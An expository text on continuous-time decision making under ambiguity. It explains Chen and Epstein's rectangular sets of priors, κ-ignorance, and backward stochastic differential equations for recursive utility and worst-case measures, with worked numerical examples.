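Under Q, the drift falls to 2.8% and the volatility stays at 16%, so the chance of losing money over a year rises from about 35% to about 43%. A return of −10%, which corresponds to W falling by 1, is about 1.2 times as likely under Q as under P, and a return of 22% is about 0.8 times as likely.

The size of θ is the change in average return per unit of volatility, and *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) interprets it the same way. It has the same units as the Sharpe ratio, which is an asset's average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. For an asset with a volatility of 5%, the same θ of 0.2 would lower the drift by only one percentage point.

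### Why the priors differ only in drift

Chen and Epstein note that every measure equivalent to P comes from some density generator. The decision maker's information consists only of the path of W, so a density process z can change only when W does. The martingale representation theorem then gives dz = φ · dW for some process φ, and the generator is θ = −φ/z. Priors equivalent to P can therefore differ in the drift they assign to W but not in the volatility.

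An observer can measure volatility from the path of W. If we divide a year into n equal intervals and add up the squared changes in W, the sum has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/n) under P. The standard deviation is about 0.09 for 250 intervals and 0.014 for 10,000, and the sum converges to 1 as n grows. A bounded drift doesn't change this limit, because it moves W by an amount of order 1/n in each interval, far less than the typical shock of 1/√n.

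A prior under which the asset's volatility is 20% instead of 16% requires W to have a volatility of 1.25, so the sum of squares converges to about 1.56. The paths with a limit of 1 have probability one under P and probability zero under this prior. Epstein and Ji use this argument to show that two priors with different constant volatilities are mutually singular, meaning that each puts all its probability on paths that have probability zero under the other, so no density can turn one into the other.

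Drift leaves no such trace. The best estimate of drift from a year of observations is the total change in W over the year, which has a standard deviation of 1 no matter how often W is observed. After 25 years, the average return on the asset above has a standard error of 16/√25 = 3.2 percentage points, which equals the gap between the two drifts.

Chen and Epstein say that ambiguity is confined to drift because the setting is Brownian and the priors must be equivalent. Epstein and Ji drop the equivalence requirement in their model so that volatility can be ambiguous too. They say economists had imposed it for technical rather than economic reasons.

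Even so, the spread of outcomes over a long horizon can differ between priors. Let θ be 0.5 when W is positive and −0.5 when W is negative, so that the drift always pulls W back towards zero. After ten years, W has a variance of 10 under P but less than 2 under this prior. The volatility at each moment is the same under both, but under this prior successive movements tend to cancel. It is the continuous-time analogue of the prior under which two coin flips tended to differ.

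### Building the set

Chen and Epstein specify a set Θ_t of permitted values for each date t and each history. A density generator θ is admissible if θ_t lies in Θ_t at every date and in every history, except on a set of probability zero. Each admissible θ gives one prior, and together these priors form the set 𝒫.

This constructs a rectangular set from one-step-ahead conditionals. In the random walk, the factor 1 − θδW is the ratio of the next step's probability under Q to its probability under P, so choosing θ_t amounts to choosing a one-step-ahead conditional. The choice at one date or in one history does not restrict the choice elsewhere, so 𝒫 contains every combination of permitted choices. Θ_t may also depend on what the decision maker has observed, which allows for learning.

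Four conditions on Θ_t make the construction work:

- One bounded region contains Θ_t at every date and in every history. Novikov's condition then holds for every admissible θ, so each one generates a genuine probability measure.
- Each Θ_t is compact and convex. Compactness means that it is closed as well as bounded, so a worst value exists. Convexity ensures that mixtures of priors stay in 𝒫.
- Θ_t varies with the date and the history in a measurable way, using only information available at t. The worst values at different dates and histories can then fit together into a single process θ.
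- Θ_t always contains zero. Since θ = 0 generates P itself, this puts P in the set.

The second condition works through a short calculation. If θ¹ and θ² generate two priors with density processes z¹ and z², the half-and-half mixture of the priors has the generator

(z¹θ¹ + z²θ²) / (z¹ + z²).

As on the tree, this is a weighted average of the two values, so it lies in a convex Θ_t whenever they do.

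The fourth condition is a mild restriction, because any prior in the set can serve as the reference measure. Suppose an investor believes that the drift of an asset with a volatility of 16% lies between 1% and 5%. A reference drift of 6% would violate the condition. Changing it to 3% satisfies the condition, with θ ranging from −0.125 to 0.125, and leaves the investor's beliefs about the asset unchanged.

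Chen and Epstein show in Theorem 2.1 that, under these conditions, the set of priors contains P and is convex, and that every prior in it is equivalent to P. Bayes' rule therefore applies to every prior after any event that has positive probability under one of them.

The priors also satisfy a stronger, uniform version of equivalence: an event that is rare enough under P is rare under all of them at once. If |θ| never exceeds k, then

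Q(A) ≤ e^(k²T/2) √P(A)

for every prior Q in the set. With k = 0.5 and a horizon of one year, an event that has a chance of one in a million under P has a chance of at most about one in 900 under any other prior. The decision maker can doubt the odds without treating remote disasters as likely.

The set is also compact, in a sense suited to probability measures, so that for any payoff with finite variance under P some prior actually attains the lowest expected value. The theorem's last part goes further. For any such payoff X there is one prior Q* in the set for which

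E_Q*[X | F_t] = min over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[X | F_t]

at every date t. A single prior is therefore the worst not only today but after every history. No prior had this property in the two-flip example with a common chance of heads. Here θ can take a different value after each history, and one admissible process can collect all the worst values.

### A budget for doubt

A limit on the total amount of doubt works differently. As an example of a set that is not rectangular, Chen and Epstein mention the density generators that satisfy

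E[ ∫₀ᵀ |θ_s|² ds ] ≤ B

for some fixed B. Here a larger θ at one date leaves less for other dates. Take a horizon of two years and B = 0.04. One permitted generator has θ = 0.2 in the first year and zero in the second, and another has zero in the first year and 0.2 in the second. A rectangular set that contains both must also contain the generator with 0.2 in both years, but this uses up 0.08.

Making the set rectangular would add far more than that. The budget permits θ = 2 in the second year if θ takes this value only after an event with a probability of 1%, since 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. We can divide the possible first-year histories into a hundred such events. The rectangular hull must combine the corresponding generators, so it permits θ = 2 in the second year after every history. With rarer events, the same argument gives even larger values, so the hull places no limit on θ in the second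 year.

Hansen and Sargent face this problem with relative entropy, a common measure of the statistical distance between two probability measures. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is half the expected value under Q of ∫|θ_s|² ds. They point out that an upper bound on total relative entropy does not give a rectangular set, so they also restrict how relative entropy can change from each moment to the next, which limits θ separately at every date and in every state.

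The two kinds of limit can nevertheless lead to the same decision. In *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), an investor divides wealth between a safe asset and one stock over T years, with a total budget c for doubt about the stock's drift. The worst case spreads the doubt evenly over time, lowering the drift by √(2c/T) times the volatility. If √(2c/T) is below the stock's Sharpe ratio, the investor follows the same strategy as when θ may range between −√(2c/T) and √(2c/T) at every moment. With c = 0.2 and T = 10, for example, θ may range between −0.2 and 0.2. The strategies match in this investment problem, but the budgeted set is still not rectangular.

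### Sets stable under pasting

Work on financial risk also led mathematicians to this kind of set. In *The Structure of m-Stable Sets*, Delbaen (2003) studied sets of probability measures that are multiplicatively stable, or m-stable. In an m-stable set, following one prior from the set up to some date and another from then on gives a prior that is also in the set. The date τ may be random, as long as the person knows when it has come, and is called a stopping time. "The first day on which the fund is down 10%" is a stopping time, but "the day on which the fund reaches its lowest point of the year" is not.

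*Minimal Reflected BSDEs and Superhedging of Irregular American Claims* (2026) gives a compact formula for the combined, or pasted, measure. If Q₁ applies until τ and Q₂ afterwards, the probability of an event B is

E_Q₁[ Q₂(B | F_τ) ].

The person averages the second prior's conditional probabilities at τ, weighting them by the first prior. The pasted prior has density generator θ¹ until τ and θ² afterwards. If both generators always lie in Θ_t, so does the combination, which makes a Chen–Epstein set stable under pasting. The person may also switch to different priors after different events, as long as they can tell at τ which event has occurred. The definition of rectangularity on a tree allowed the same freedom.

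Delbaen also proved a converse. If a closed, convex set of priors contains P and is stable under pasting, and one continuous martingale, such as a Brownian motion, drives all the density processes, then each date and history has a closed, convex set of drift changes that contains zero. The priors in the original set that are equivalent to P are exactly those whose drift changes always lie in these sets. On a Brownian filtration, specifying the set moment by moment, as Chen and Epstein do, is therefore the only way to obtain a closed, convex set with this stability. Their boundedness condition is an extra restriction, since Delbaen's sets of drift changes can be unbounded and even allow every drift.

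The difficult step in the proof is to show that the permitted drift changes form a convex set. Stability allows a person to switch between two generators but does not directly allow averaging them. Delbaen divides time into ever shorter intervals and, on each, mixes the two corresponding measures equally. As the intervals shrink, the resulting density converges to that of the prior whose generator is the average of the two. Since the set of priors is closed, it contains this prior.

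Delbaen's results also show how much a set of priors can grow when one makes it stable. One example is the set of all priors that make no event more than K times as likely as P does, for some K above 1. If all martingales in the filtration are continuous, the smallest closed, convex and stable set that contains these priors consists of every probability measure that gives probability zero to the events P rules out. If K = 2, we can split any prior whose density process z stays above some positive number into stretches, starting a new one each time z has doubled. The density grows by a factor of at most 2 within each stretch, so each stretch comes from a permitted prior. Pasting the stretches together reproduces the original prior, however large z becomes. Pasting therefore does not preserve a cap on the final density, although it does preserve a cap on θ at each moment.

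### κ-ignorance and IID ambiguity

The simplest Chen–Epstein sets use the same Θ_t at every date and in every history. In κ-ignorance, each component of θ may take any value between −κ_i and κ_i, so Θ_t is an interval if W has one component and a box if it has several. A component of W with κ_i = 0 is purely risky, because it has the same distribution under every prior. For the asset with a drift of 6% and a volatility of 16%, κ = 0.2 means the drift may be anywhere between 2.8% and 9.2% at each moment.

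The limits can also depend on a person's actions. Dumav (2021), in *Moral Hazard, Dynamic Incentives, and Ambiguous Perceptions*, studies a worker whose effort a raises a firm's output by an uncertain amount. The average rate of output may be anything from a − κ(a) to a + κ(a), so each level of effort has its own set of priors. Once the worker has chosen an effort plan, the construction is the same as in Chen and Epstein.

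Chen and Epstein use the term IID ambiguity (from "independent and identically distributed") for the more general case in which Θ_t is always the same compact, convex set K containing zero. The term describes the set of possibilities, which is the same at each moment whatever has happened before. Under an individual prior, θ can still vary over time and with the history. Chen and Epstein compare the increments of W to draws from a sequence of urns, where the decision maker knows equally little about each urn and learns nothing about the next urn from the previous ones.

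The shape of K determines whether several components of θ can take their worst values at once. Suppose W has two components and a portfolio has a volatility of 16% with respect to each. If K is a box that lets each component of θ range from −0.2 to 0.2, the worst choice is 0.2 for both, and the portfolio's drift falls by 6.4 percentage points. If K is instead a disc of radius 0.2, setting one component to 0.2 forces the other to be zero. The worst choice is then about 0.14 for each, and the drift falls by about 4.5 points. Both shapes give rectangular sets of priors, because rectangularity requires that choices of θ combine freely across dates and histories, not that the components of θ vary independently of each other.

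Under P, the increments of W are independent of the past, and their distribution depends only on the length of the interval. Many priors in the set lack these properties, including the one under which W drifts back towards zero. Chen and Epstein show (Theorem 3.1) that the decision maker's utility still reflects these properties.

Independence means that if a plan's consumption is fixed until date r and afterwards depends only on how W changes after r, then its utility before r is the same in every history. Stationarity means that if two such plans provide the same consumption before r, the decision maker ranks them at the start as they would if the problem began at r with only the remaining horizon ahead. Third, if consumption at each date depends only on the current value of W, then so does utility. All three properties hold because K never changes and the decision maker therefore faces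 the same range of drifts from r onwards, whatever W did before.

In the last part of the theorem, on independence between the components of W, Chen and Epstein state that under κ-ignorance, where K is a box, utility depends only on the first component if consumption does. The argument extends to any constant K, although they suggest that the result can fail for other shapes. Only the first component of θ affects such a plan, and its range is the same at every moment whatever the second component of W has done. The box is special for plans that depend on both components, because only with a box can the decision maker choose the worst drift for each component separately.

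## How is utility calculated, and why do plans stay consistent?

Chen and Epstein value a plan by its lowest utility over a rectangular set of priors. They derive an equation that gives this minimum directly and implies that the decision maker's preferences are dynamically consistent.

### Utility under one prior

Let a plan c provide consumption c_t at each date t up to a horizon T. Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, defined its utility from date t onwards as the solution of

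V_t = E[ ∫_t^T f(c_s, V_s) ds | F_t ].

The aggregator f is the rate at which consumption adds to utility, and it may depend on the utility still to come. Utility V appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve for it.

The simplest aggregator is f(c, v) = u(c) − βv. Over each short interval Δ, the term −βv takes a fraction βΔ off the utility still to come. These reductions compound, and the solution is ordinary discounted expected utility:

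V_t = E[ ∫_t^T e^(−β(s−t)) u(c_s) ds | F_t ].

Other aggregators allow for tastes that this formula rules out. Duffie and Epstein compare three plans that all provide the same consumption in the first year and either low or high consumption in each later year:

- One coin, tossed at the end of the first year, fixes the level for all later years.
- Each later year has its own coin, and the person learns all the results at the end of the first year.
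- Each later year has its own coin, and the person learns each result only when that year begins.

Discounted expected utility ranks the three equally, because the chance of high consumption in any later year is one half under each. But a person might prefer separate coins because they spread the risk, or might care how early the results arrive. In the formula, the curvature of u represents both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. A more general f can separate the two.

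### The lowest utility over the set

To allow for ambiguity, Chen and Epstein replace the expectation under P with the expectation under each prior Q in turn. This gives a utility V^Q for every prior, and the decision maker's utility is the lowest of them at each date:

V_t = min over Q in 𝒫 of V_t^Q.

With f(c, v) = u(c) − βv, this becomes

V_t = min over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ ∫_t^T e^(−β(s−t)) u(c_s) ds | F_t ],

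the continuous-time version of the formula that Epstein and Schneider derived from axioms on a tree. The set contains infinitely many priors, so nobody could calculate V by working out each V^Q separately. On a tree, the decision maker can instead work backwards one step at a time. The equivalent in continuous time is a backward stochastic differential equation, or BSDE.

### Solving an equation backwards

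An ordinary stochastic differential equation starts from a known value today and adds drift and shocks. Utility is instead known only at the end, where V_T = 0. Because V_t may depend only on what the decision maker knows at t, the equation can't be solved by simply reversing time.

Suppose, for example, that a process Y has no drift and must equal a random payoff X at date T. The solution is Y_t = E[X | F_t], the expected payoff given the information available at date t, since setting Y equal to X throughout would require knowledge of the future. Y moves with each shock according to dY_t = σ_t · dW_t, and the volatility σ must be whatever brings Y to X at date T. Solving a BSDE therefore means finding both Y and σ.

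El Karoui, Peng and Quenez (1997), in *Backward Stochastic Differential Equations in Finance*, use option pricing as an example. There X is what the option's seller will owe at T, Y is the money the seller needs at each date to be sure of paying it, and σ determines the portfolio the seller must hold.

Jean-Michel Bismut studied linear equations of this kind in 1973, and Étienne Pardoux and Shige Peng proved the general existence theorem in 1990. The theorem requires the drift to be Lipschitz in both unknowns, meaning that a change in Y or σ alters the drift by at most a fixed multiple of that change. There is then exactly one square-integrable solution, provided that the terminal value and the drift at Y = σ = 0 (in total over time) have finite variance. El Karoui and colleagues prove this by a fixed-point argument. They guess Y and σ, insert the guess into the drift, solve the easier equation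 that results, and repeat. With a suitable measure of distance, each round shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a fixed factor, so the guesses converge to a single solution.

### Deriving the equation for utility

Start with one prior, P. The integral equation for V^P implies that

V_t^P + ∫_0^t f(c_s, V_s^P) ds = E[ ∫_0^T f(c_s, V_s^P) ds | F_t ].

The right side is a martingale, because it is the conditional expectation of a fixed random total. By the martingale representation theorem, it can change only through shocks to W, so its change is σ^P · dW for some process σ^P. Therefore

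dV^P = −f(c, V^P) dt + σ^P · dW.

The same argument works for any other prior Q in the set, with the Brownian motion W^Q in place of W. If θ is the density generator of Q, then dW^Q = dW + θ dt by Girsanov's theorem, and so

dV^Q = [ −f(c, V^Q) + θ · σ^Q ] dt + σ^Q · dW.

The priors differ only in the term θ · σ^Q. This suggests that the lowest utility solves the equation in which θ · σ is as large as possible at every moment:

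dV = [ −f(c, V) + max over θ in Θ_t of θ · σ ] dt + σ · dW, with V_T = 0.

A maximum appears here, although utility is a minimum over priors, because the equation fixes the end of the path and not its beginning. If V must rise faster to reach zero at T, it must start lower. The integral form makes this clearer:

V_t = E[ ∫_t^T ( f(c_s, V_s) − max over θ in Θ_s of θ · σ_s ) ds | F_t ].

The maximum is subtracted continuously over time to account for ambiguity, so the largest value gives the lowest utility. Chen and Epstein point out that writing the volatility of utility as −σ would turn the maximum into a minimum.

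Under κ-ignorance, each component of θ can be chosen separately. The largest value of θ_i σ_i is κ_i|σ_i|, so the ambiguity penalty is the sum of these terms, κ · |σ|.

For example, let consumption be c_t = 20 + W_t for ten years, with f(c, v) = c and κ = 0.2. The solution is

V_t = (10 − t) c_t − 0.1 (10 − t)², with σ_t = 10 − t.

At the start, utility is 200 − 10 = 190. Consumption has a volatility of 1 throughout, but utility has a volatility of 10 at first, because an early shock changes consumption in all the remaining years. The deduction for ambiguity is therefore 2 per year at the start and falls to zero at the end.

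Ambiguity does not reduce utility if consumption is certain, because σ is then zero, or if consumption depends only on components of W whose probabilities the decision maker knows.

Duffie and Epstein's framework also has a penalty for risk, which is visible before they simplify the framework by rescaling utility. That penalty is proportional to |σ|², so halving σ cuts it to a quarter, whereas the penalty κ · |σ| falls only by half. Duffie and Epstein derived their equation by assuming that attitudes to small risks are smooth, which rules out a penalty proportional to |σ|. Chen and Epstein therefore attribute the κ · |σ| penalty to ambiguity aversion, not risk aversion.

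### Proving that the equation gives the minimum

Chen and Epstein's Theorem 2.2 assumes the conditions on Θ_t from their construction of the set of priors. It also assumes that f is Lipschitz in v, with some constant L, and that E[∫_0^T f(c_t, 0)² dt] is finite. Under these conditions, the BSDE has exactly one solution, it equals the minimum of V^Q over the set at every date, and a single prior attains the minimum at all dates.

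Existence requires the ambiguity term, max θ · σ, to be Lipschitz in σ. Suppose that |θ| never exceeds k, and let θ* attain the maximum for σ. Since θ* is also available for σ′, the term at σ exceeds the term at σ′ by at most θ* · (σ − σ′), which is at most k|σ − σ′|. The same bound holds with σ and σ′ exchanged, so the term is Lipschitz, and Pardoux and Peng's theorem gives a unique solution.

To show that no prior in the set gives less than V, Chen and Epstein use the comparison theorem for BSDEs. If two such equations have the same terminal value and one always has the larger drift, its solution is never higher. The argument is short enough to give for this case. Take a prior Q with generator θ, and let D = V^Q − V. Let b be the amount by which the largest possible charge exceeds the one that θ gives,

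b_t = (max over θ′ in Θ_t of θ′ · σ_t) − θ_t · σ_t,

which is never negative. Let a be the slope of f between V and V^Q, that is, f(c, V^Q) − f(c, V) divided by D, or zero where D is zero. Subtracting the two equations and writing the result in terms of W^Q gives

dD = −(aD + b) dt + (σ^Q − σ) · dW^Q, with D_T = 0.

This equation is linear in D, and its solution is

D_t = E_Q[ ∫_t^T exp(∫_t^s a_r dr) b_s ds | F_t ].

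The quantity inside the expectation is never negative, so V^Q is never below V. In the ten-year example, P has θ = 0, so b_t = 0.2(10 − t) and a = 0. The formula gives a gap of 10 at the start, the difference between 200 and 190.

The last step is to find a prior for which the gap is zero. At each date and in each history, some θ in Θ_t maximises θ · σ, because Θ_t is compact. Chen and Epstein use a measurable selection theorem to combine these maximisers into one process, θ*, that uses only the information available at each date. This process is admissible and generates a prior Q* in the set. For Q*, b is always zero, so V^Q* = V at every date.

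### Where rectangularity enters

The proof uses rectangularity to conclude that Q* belongs to the set. Each value of θ* lies in the corresponding Θ_t, which is all that membership in a rectangular set requires. If the set is not rectangular, we can define Θ_t as the set of all values that its members take at t. The comparison argument still shows that V^Q is never below the solution of the BSDE. But θ* may combine values from different members, in which case the set may contain no prior that attains that solution.

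Suppose an investor is sure that θ is constant over two years and lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After two years, a contract pays the change in W over the first year minus its change over the second. Its expected payoff at the start is −θ + θ = 0 for every constant θ, so an investor who values it by its lowest expected payoff values it at 0. The contract's value has a volatility of 1 in the first year and −1 in the second, so the BSDE subtracts 0.2 for each year and gives −0.4. The corresponding θ* is 0.2 in the first year and −0.2 in the second, which the investor has ruled out because it is not constant.

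As with the two coin flips that shared one chance of heads, this investor's preferences are inconsistent over time. After one year, the second part of the contract is worth −0.2, whatever happened in the first.

### From the equation to consistent plans

With a rectangular set, utility satisfies a recursion over any interval from t to a later date τ:

V_t = min over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ ∫_t^τ f(c_s, V_s) ds + V_τ | F_t ].

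The utilities inside the expectation are themselves minima, so the decision maker can calculate V_τ first and then treat it as a payoff. Chen and Epstein prove the recursion for aggregators that fall as v rises, then reduce the general case to this one by multiplying utility by an exponential function of time.

We can also get the recursion from the BSDE. Written in terms of W^Q, the drift of V is −f(c, V) + b. Integrating from t to τ gives

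V_t = E_Q[ ∫_t^τ f(c_s, V_s) ds + V_τ | F_t ] − E_Q[ ∫_t^τ b_s ds | F_t ].

The last expectation is nonnegative for every Q and zero for Q*, so V_t is at most the first expectation, with equality when Q = Q*.

Now let c and c′ be two plans that agree until τ, with V_τ(c′) ≥ V_τ(c) in every state. Because consumption is the same until τ, the recursion applies the same aggregator to both plans over that period, and their utilities solve the same BSDE with different values at τ. Let Q′ be a worst prior for c′. Repeating the comparison argument under Q′ gives

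V_0(c′) − V_0(c) ≥ E_Q′[ e^(−Lτ) ( V_τ(c′) − V_τ(c) ) ].

The right side is not negative, so the decision maker does not prefer c at the start. If c′ is strictly better at τ with positive probability under P, the same is true under Q′, because the two measures are equivalent. The right side is then positive, so the decision maker strictly prefers c′ at the start. The date τ may also be a stopping time.

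Duffie and Epstein derived consistency for a single prior in a similar way, by showing that raising utility at τ raises it at every earlier date. The extension to a set of priors relies on both rectangularity and Brownian motion. Pearce and co-authors, in *A General Comparison Theorem for Backward Stochastic Differential Equations*, note that the comparison theorem can fail when something other than Brownian motion drives the equation, and give a condition that restores it.

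### Peng's g-expectations

If there is no consumption before T and the plan ends with a payoff X, the BSDE becomes

dY = [ max over θ in Θ_t of θ · σ ] dt + σ · dW, with Y_T = X.

The equation's solution is the lowest conditional expectation of X over the set of priors. Peng had already studied a wider class of such equations, in which another Lipschitz function g of Y and σ can replace the maximum. He required g to be zero whenever σ is zero, so that the value of a sure payoff is the payoff itself. The solution at date t is the conditional g-expectation of X, written 𝓔[X | F_t].

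A g-expectation keeps some properties of an ordinary expectation. A payoff that is higher in every state has a higher value, which Peng's *Dynamically Consistent Nonlinear Evaluations and Expectations* derives from the comparison theorem. It also satisfies

𝓔[X] = 𝓔[ 𝓔[X | F_t] ].

This is the law of iterated expectations, which generally fails for a minimum over priors. A g-expectation satisfies the law but is usually not additive, so the values of two complementary bets need not add up to 1, as with Ellsberg's Urn I.

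El Karoui and colleagues show that if the generator of such an equation (minus the drift in the notation used here) is concave in Y and σ, the solution is the lowest value over a family of linear equations, some of which may carry a penalty. *Recursive utility optimization with concave coefficients* (2016) works this out for κ-ignorance. In that case the penalty is zero and the family has one equation for each drift change whose components stay between −κ_i and κ_i, so the minimum is taken over Chen and Epstein's set of priors.

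Coquet, Hu and colleagues (2002) prove a converse in *Filtration-consistent nonlinear expectations and related g-expectations*. They start with any rule for valuing payoffs that preserves constants, ranks higher payoffs above lower ones and has consistent conditional values. They show that, under fairly general assumptions, the value of a payoff over time solves a BSDE. Consistency over time therefore leads to such an equation even if one doesn't begin with a set of priors.

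Choquet expectation also values payoffs under ambiguity, but it uses a single capacity. A capacity assigns a number to each event, as a probability measure does, but the number for the union of two disjoint events need not equal the sum of their numbers. The natural capacity for a maxmin decision maker assigns each event its lowest probability across the set of priors. However, *Choquet expectation and Peng's g-expectation* proves that no capacity gives the maxmin value of every payoff with finite variance when the adjustment for ambiguity is proportional to |σ|, as it is under κ-ignorance with one Brownian motion.

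### The aggregator that the theorem leaves out

Theorem 2.2 covers f(c, v) = u(c) − βv if E[∫_0^T u(c_t)² dt] is finite, because the slope of f in v is always −β. It does not cover the Kreps–Porteus aggregator, which Chen and Epstein use for their results on asset prices. With β as the discount rate, this is

f(c, v) = [ c^ρ − β(αv)^(ρ/α) ] / [ ρ(αv)^(ρ/α − 1) ].

The parameter ρ determines how willing a person is to shift consumption between dates, and 1 − α is the person's relative risk aversion. If α = ρ, this is the discounted case with u(c) = c^ρ/ρ. Otherwise f contains the power (αv)^(1 − ρ/α), whose slope in v is unbounded, so f is not Lipschitz.

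More than one process can then satisfy the equation. For example, if α = ½, ρ = ¼, there is no discounting and consumption is fixed at 1, the aggregator is 4√(v/2) and the equation is dV/dt = −4√(V/2) with V_T = 0. Both V_t = 2(T − t)² and the constant V_t = 0 are solutions. *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026) describes the same problem for α/ρ > 1 and notes that one must select the economically meaningful solution.

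Chen and Epstein acknowledge that their theorem does not apply. They assume that an optimum exists and work out its properties. In a simple case they can give utility explicitly. If consumption has a constant average growth rate μ and volatility s, and κ-ignorance holds, utility is proportional to c_t^α/α, and the factor in front depends on consumption only through the adjusted growth rate

μ − ½(1 − α)s² − κ|s|.

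With μ = 2%, s = 2%, α = −1 and κ = 0.2, risk lowers this rate by 0.04 percentage points and ambiguity lowers it by 0.4 percentage points. When the growth rate or the volatility varies, there is usually no such formula, and existence needs a separate proof.

### Later existence results

Most of these proofs concern a single prior. Duffie and Lions (1992), in *PDE solutions of stochastic differential utility*, had already proved existence and uniqueness for Kreps–Porteus utility when consumption depends on a Markov process. The future of such a process depends on its past only through its current state, so utility is a function of that state and solves a partial differential equation. The proof assumes a limit on how fast consumption can grow with the state. For one infinite-horizon case, they showed that if consumption grows too fast, there is no utility that stays above a positive level.

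Mark Schroder and Costis Skiadas gave conditions in 1999 that do not require a Markov process. For the same preferences, also called Epstein–Zin, *Consumption investment optimization with Epstein-Zin utility in incomplete markets* (2015) added existence, uniqueness and concavity for α/ρ < 0 over a finite horizon. This range includes people whose relative risk aversion and elasticity of substitution between dates both exceed 1, a common assumption in applied work.

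The comparison argument explains why the ratio α/ρ matters. It used the Lipschitz condition to keep exp(∫ a_r dr) from becoming infinite, for which an upper limit on the slope a is enough. The slope of the Kreps–Porteus aggregator in v is

(α/ρ − 1) c^ρ (αv)^(−ρ/α) − βα/ρ.

If α/ρ is at most 1, the first term is never positive and the slope has an upper limit. If α/ρ exceeds 1, the first term is positive and can grow without limit as v approaches zero, as it does in the example with two solutions. *Optimal Consumption-Investment with Epstein-Zin Utility under Leverage Constraint* (2025) uses this approach to prove uniqueness in a case where f falls as v rises. To prove existence, it cuts off the aggregator where it is too steep, solves the resulting Lipschitz equation, then removes the cut-off.

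Other work relaxes the assumptions about the aggregator or markets. *BSDEs driven by |z|²/y and applications to PDEs and decision theory* (2018) proves existence for a class of non-Lipschitz aggregators. *Consumption-investment optimization with Epstein-Zin utility in unbounded non-Markovian markets* (2024) uses duality to prove existence and uniqueness when returns may be unbounded and depend on the whole past.

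An infinite horizon is harder to handle because there is no final date at which utility is known. Chen and Epstein expected their theorem to extend to this case much as Duffie and Epstein's had. For Kreps–Porteus preferences, the extension took longer. *Optimal Comfortable Consumption under Epstein-Zin utility* (2025) still described existence and uniqueness for the corresponding BSDE as little studied, and proved both for one class of consumption plans. *Infinite Horizon Optimal Consumption* (2026) proves existence and uniqueness for the problem of choosing consumption and investments, with any number of risky assets and one variable describing market conditions. Even so, *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* reports that no simple general conditions are available.

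The case of a set of priors has received less attention. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) includes multiple priors in a discrete-time model with an infinite horizon, and gives conditions under which utility exists and others under which it does not. None of the continuous-time results above combines the Kreps–Porteus aggregator with a rectangular set of priors. The difficulty comes from how the aggregator depends on v, not from the ambiguity term, which is Lipschitz in σ whenever the drift changes are bounded. For α/ρ > 1, a proof would also have to select the right solution under every prior in the set.

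## How is the worst-case measure chosen?

The worst-case measure Q* comes from the process θ* that maximises θ · σ at each date and in each history. Because the set of priors is rectangular, we can solve each maximisation separately.

### The drift moves against the plan

Under κ-ignorance, each component of θ has its own interval, and the solution is

θ*_i = κ_i sgn(σ_i),

where sgn(x) is 1 for positive x, −1 for negative x and 0 for zero. Since W has drift −θ, Q* gives component i a drift of −κ_i when the plan's utility rises with W_i, and a drift of κ_i when its utility falls with W_i. The drift shifts as far as the set allows against whatever the plan gains from.

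Under κ-ignorance, the worst-case θ depends on σ only through the signs of its components. If θ must instead lie in a disc, the worst-case θ points in the same direction as σ, so it also depends on the relative sizes of those components.

Q* therefore depends on the plan. The asset in the earlier example has a drift of 6% and a volatility of 16%. With κ = 0.2, a person evaluates buying it using a drift of 2.8%, and the same person evaluates selling it short using a drift of 9.2%. Neither figure is a forecast, because the person's belief is the whole set of priors, which is the same for both plans. The worst prior also changed with the bet in Ellsberg's experiment.

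The definition of θ* seems circular, because θ* depends on σ and σ is part of the solution that θ* affects. The BSDE resolves this by determining V and σ together. In simple cases we can also guess the sign of σ beforehand. If a plan ends in a payoff that rises with W at every level, σ is positive throughout and Q* is the prior under which W has a constant drift of −κ. The term κ|σ| becomes κσ, so the equation is linear and its solution is an ordinary expectation under that prior. *Explicit solutions for a class of nonlinear backward stochastic differential equations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) credits this shortcut to earlier work and extends it to payoffs that rise on both sides of a centre.

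### When utility does not respond to shocks

If σ is zero, then θ · σ is zero for every θ, so every permitted θ is a maximiser. When consumption is certain, for example, all priors give the same utility, so every prior is a worst case. If a plan depends only on the first component of W, the second component of θ can take any permitted value. Chen and Epstein set θ*_i to zero where σ_i is zero, but this is only a convention.

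Utility has a kink at a plan with certain consumption. In the ten-year example, let consumption now be 20 + xW_t, where x is the person's exposure to W and may be negative. As before, f(c, v) = c and κ = 0.2. Under the prior with a constant θ, utility at the start is

200 − 50θx.

For each θ this is a straight line in x, and all the lines meet at x = 0. The lowest of them at each x gives the person's utility,

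V(x) = 200 − 10|x|,

which has a slope of 10 to the left of zero and −10 to the right.

Away from the kink, one prior is enough to value small changes. A person with x = 1 who gives up a tenth of this exposure gains 1, as the prior with θ = 0.2 implies. Someone who starts from x = 0 loses 1 by moving to x = 0.1 and also loses 1 by moving to x = −0.1, because the two moves have different worst priors. Chen and Epstein show more generally that each worst prior implies its own marginal values for consumption at different dates and in different histories. With the standard aggregator, for example, the marginal value is

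e^(−βt) u′(c_t) z_t,

where z is the density process of that prior. A plan with several worst priors thus has several sets of marginal values.

If the set of times at which σ is zero has Lebesgue measure zero, the value of θ at those times has no effect, and Q* is unique.

### Consumption with steady growth

Let consumption again have a constant average growth rate μ and volatility s, and let the person have the Kreps–Porteus aggregator. Chen and Epstein give the full solution

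V_t = A_t c_t^α / α, where A_t^(ρ/α) = (1 − e^(−λ(T−t))) / λ

and

λ = β − ρ( μ − ½(1 − α)s² − κ|s| ).

We can check this by substituting it into the BSDE. If B = A^(ρ/α), the equation reduces to dB/dt = λB − 1 with B_T = 0, and the expression above solves it.

The volatility of utility is σ_t = A_t c_t^α s, which always has the same sign as s because A and c are positive. Therefore θ* = κ sgn(s) at every date, and Q* lowers average consumption growth from μ to μ − κ|s|. The person's risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption between dates affect V but not Q*.

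With the same figures as before (μ and s of 2%, α = −1 and κ = 0.2), consumption grows at 1.6% under Q*, and the adjusted growth rate in the formula for λ is 2 − 0.04 − 0.4 = 1.56%. The person is indifferent between this plan and certain consumption that starts at the same level and grows at 1.56% a year. Without ambiguity, that rate would be 1.96%. After 30 years, consumption growing at 1.56% is about 11% below consumption growing at 1.96%.

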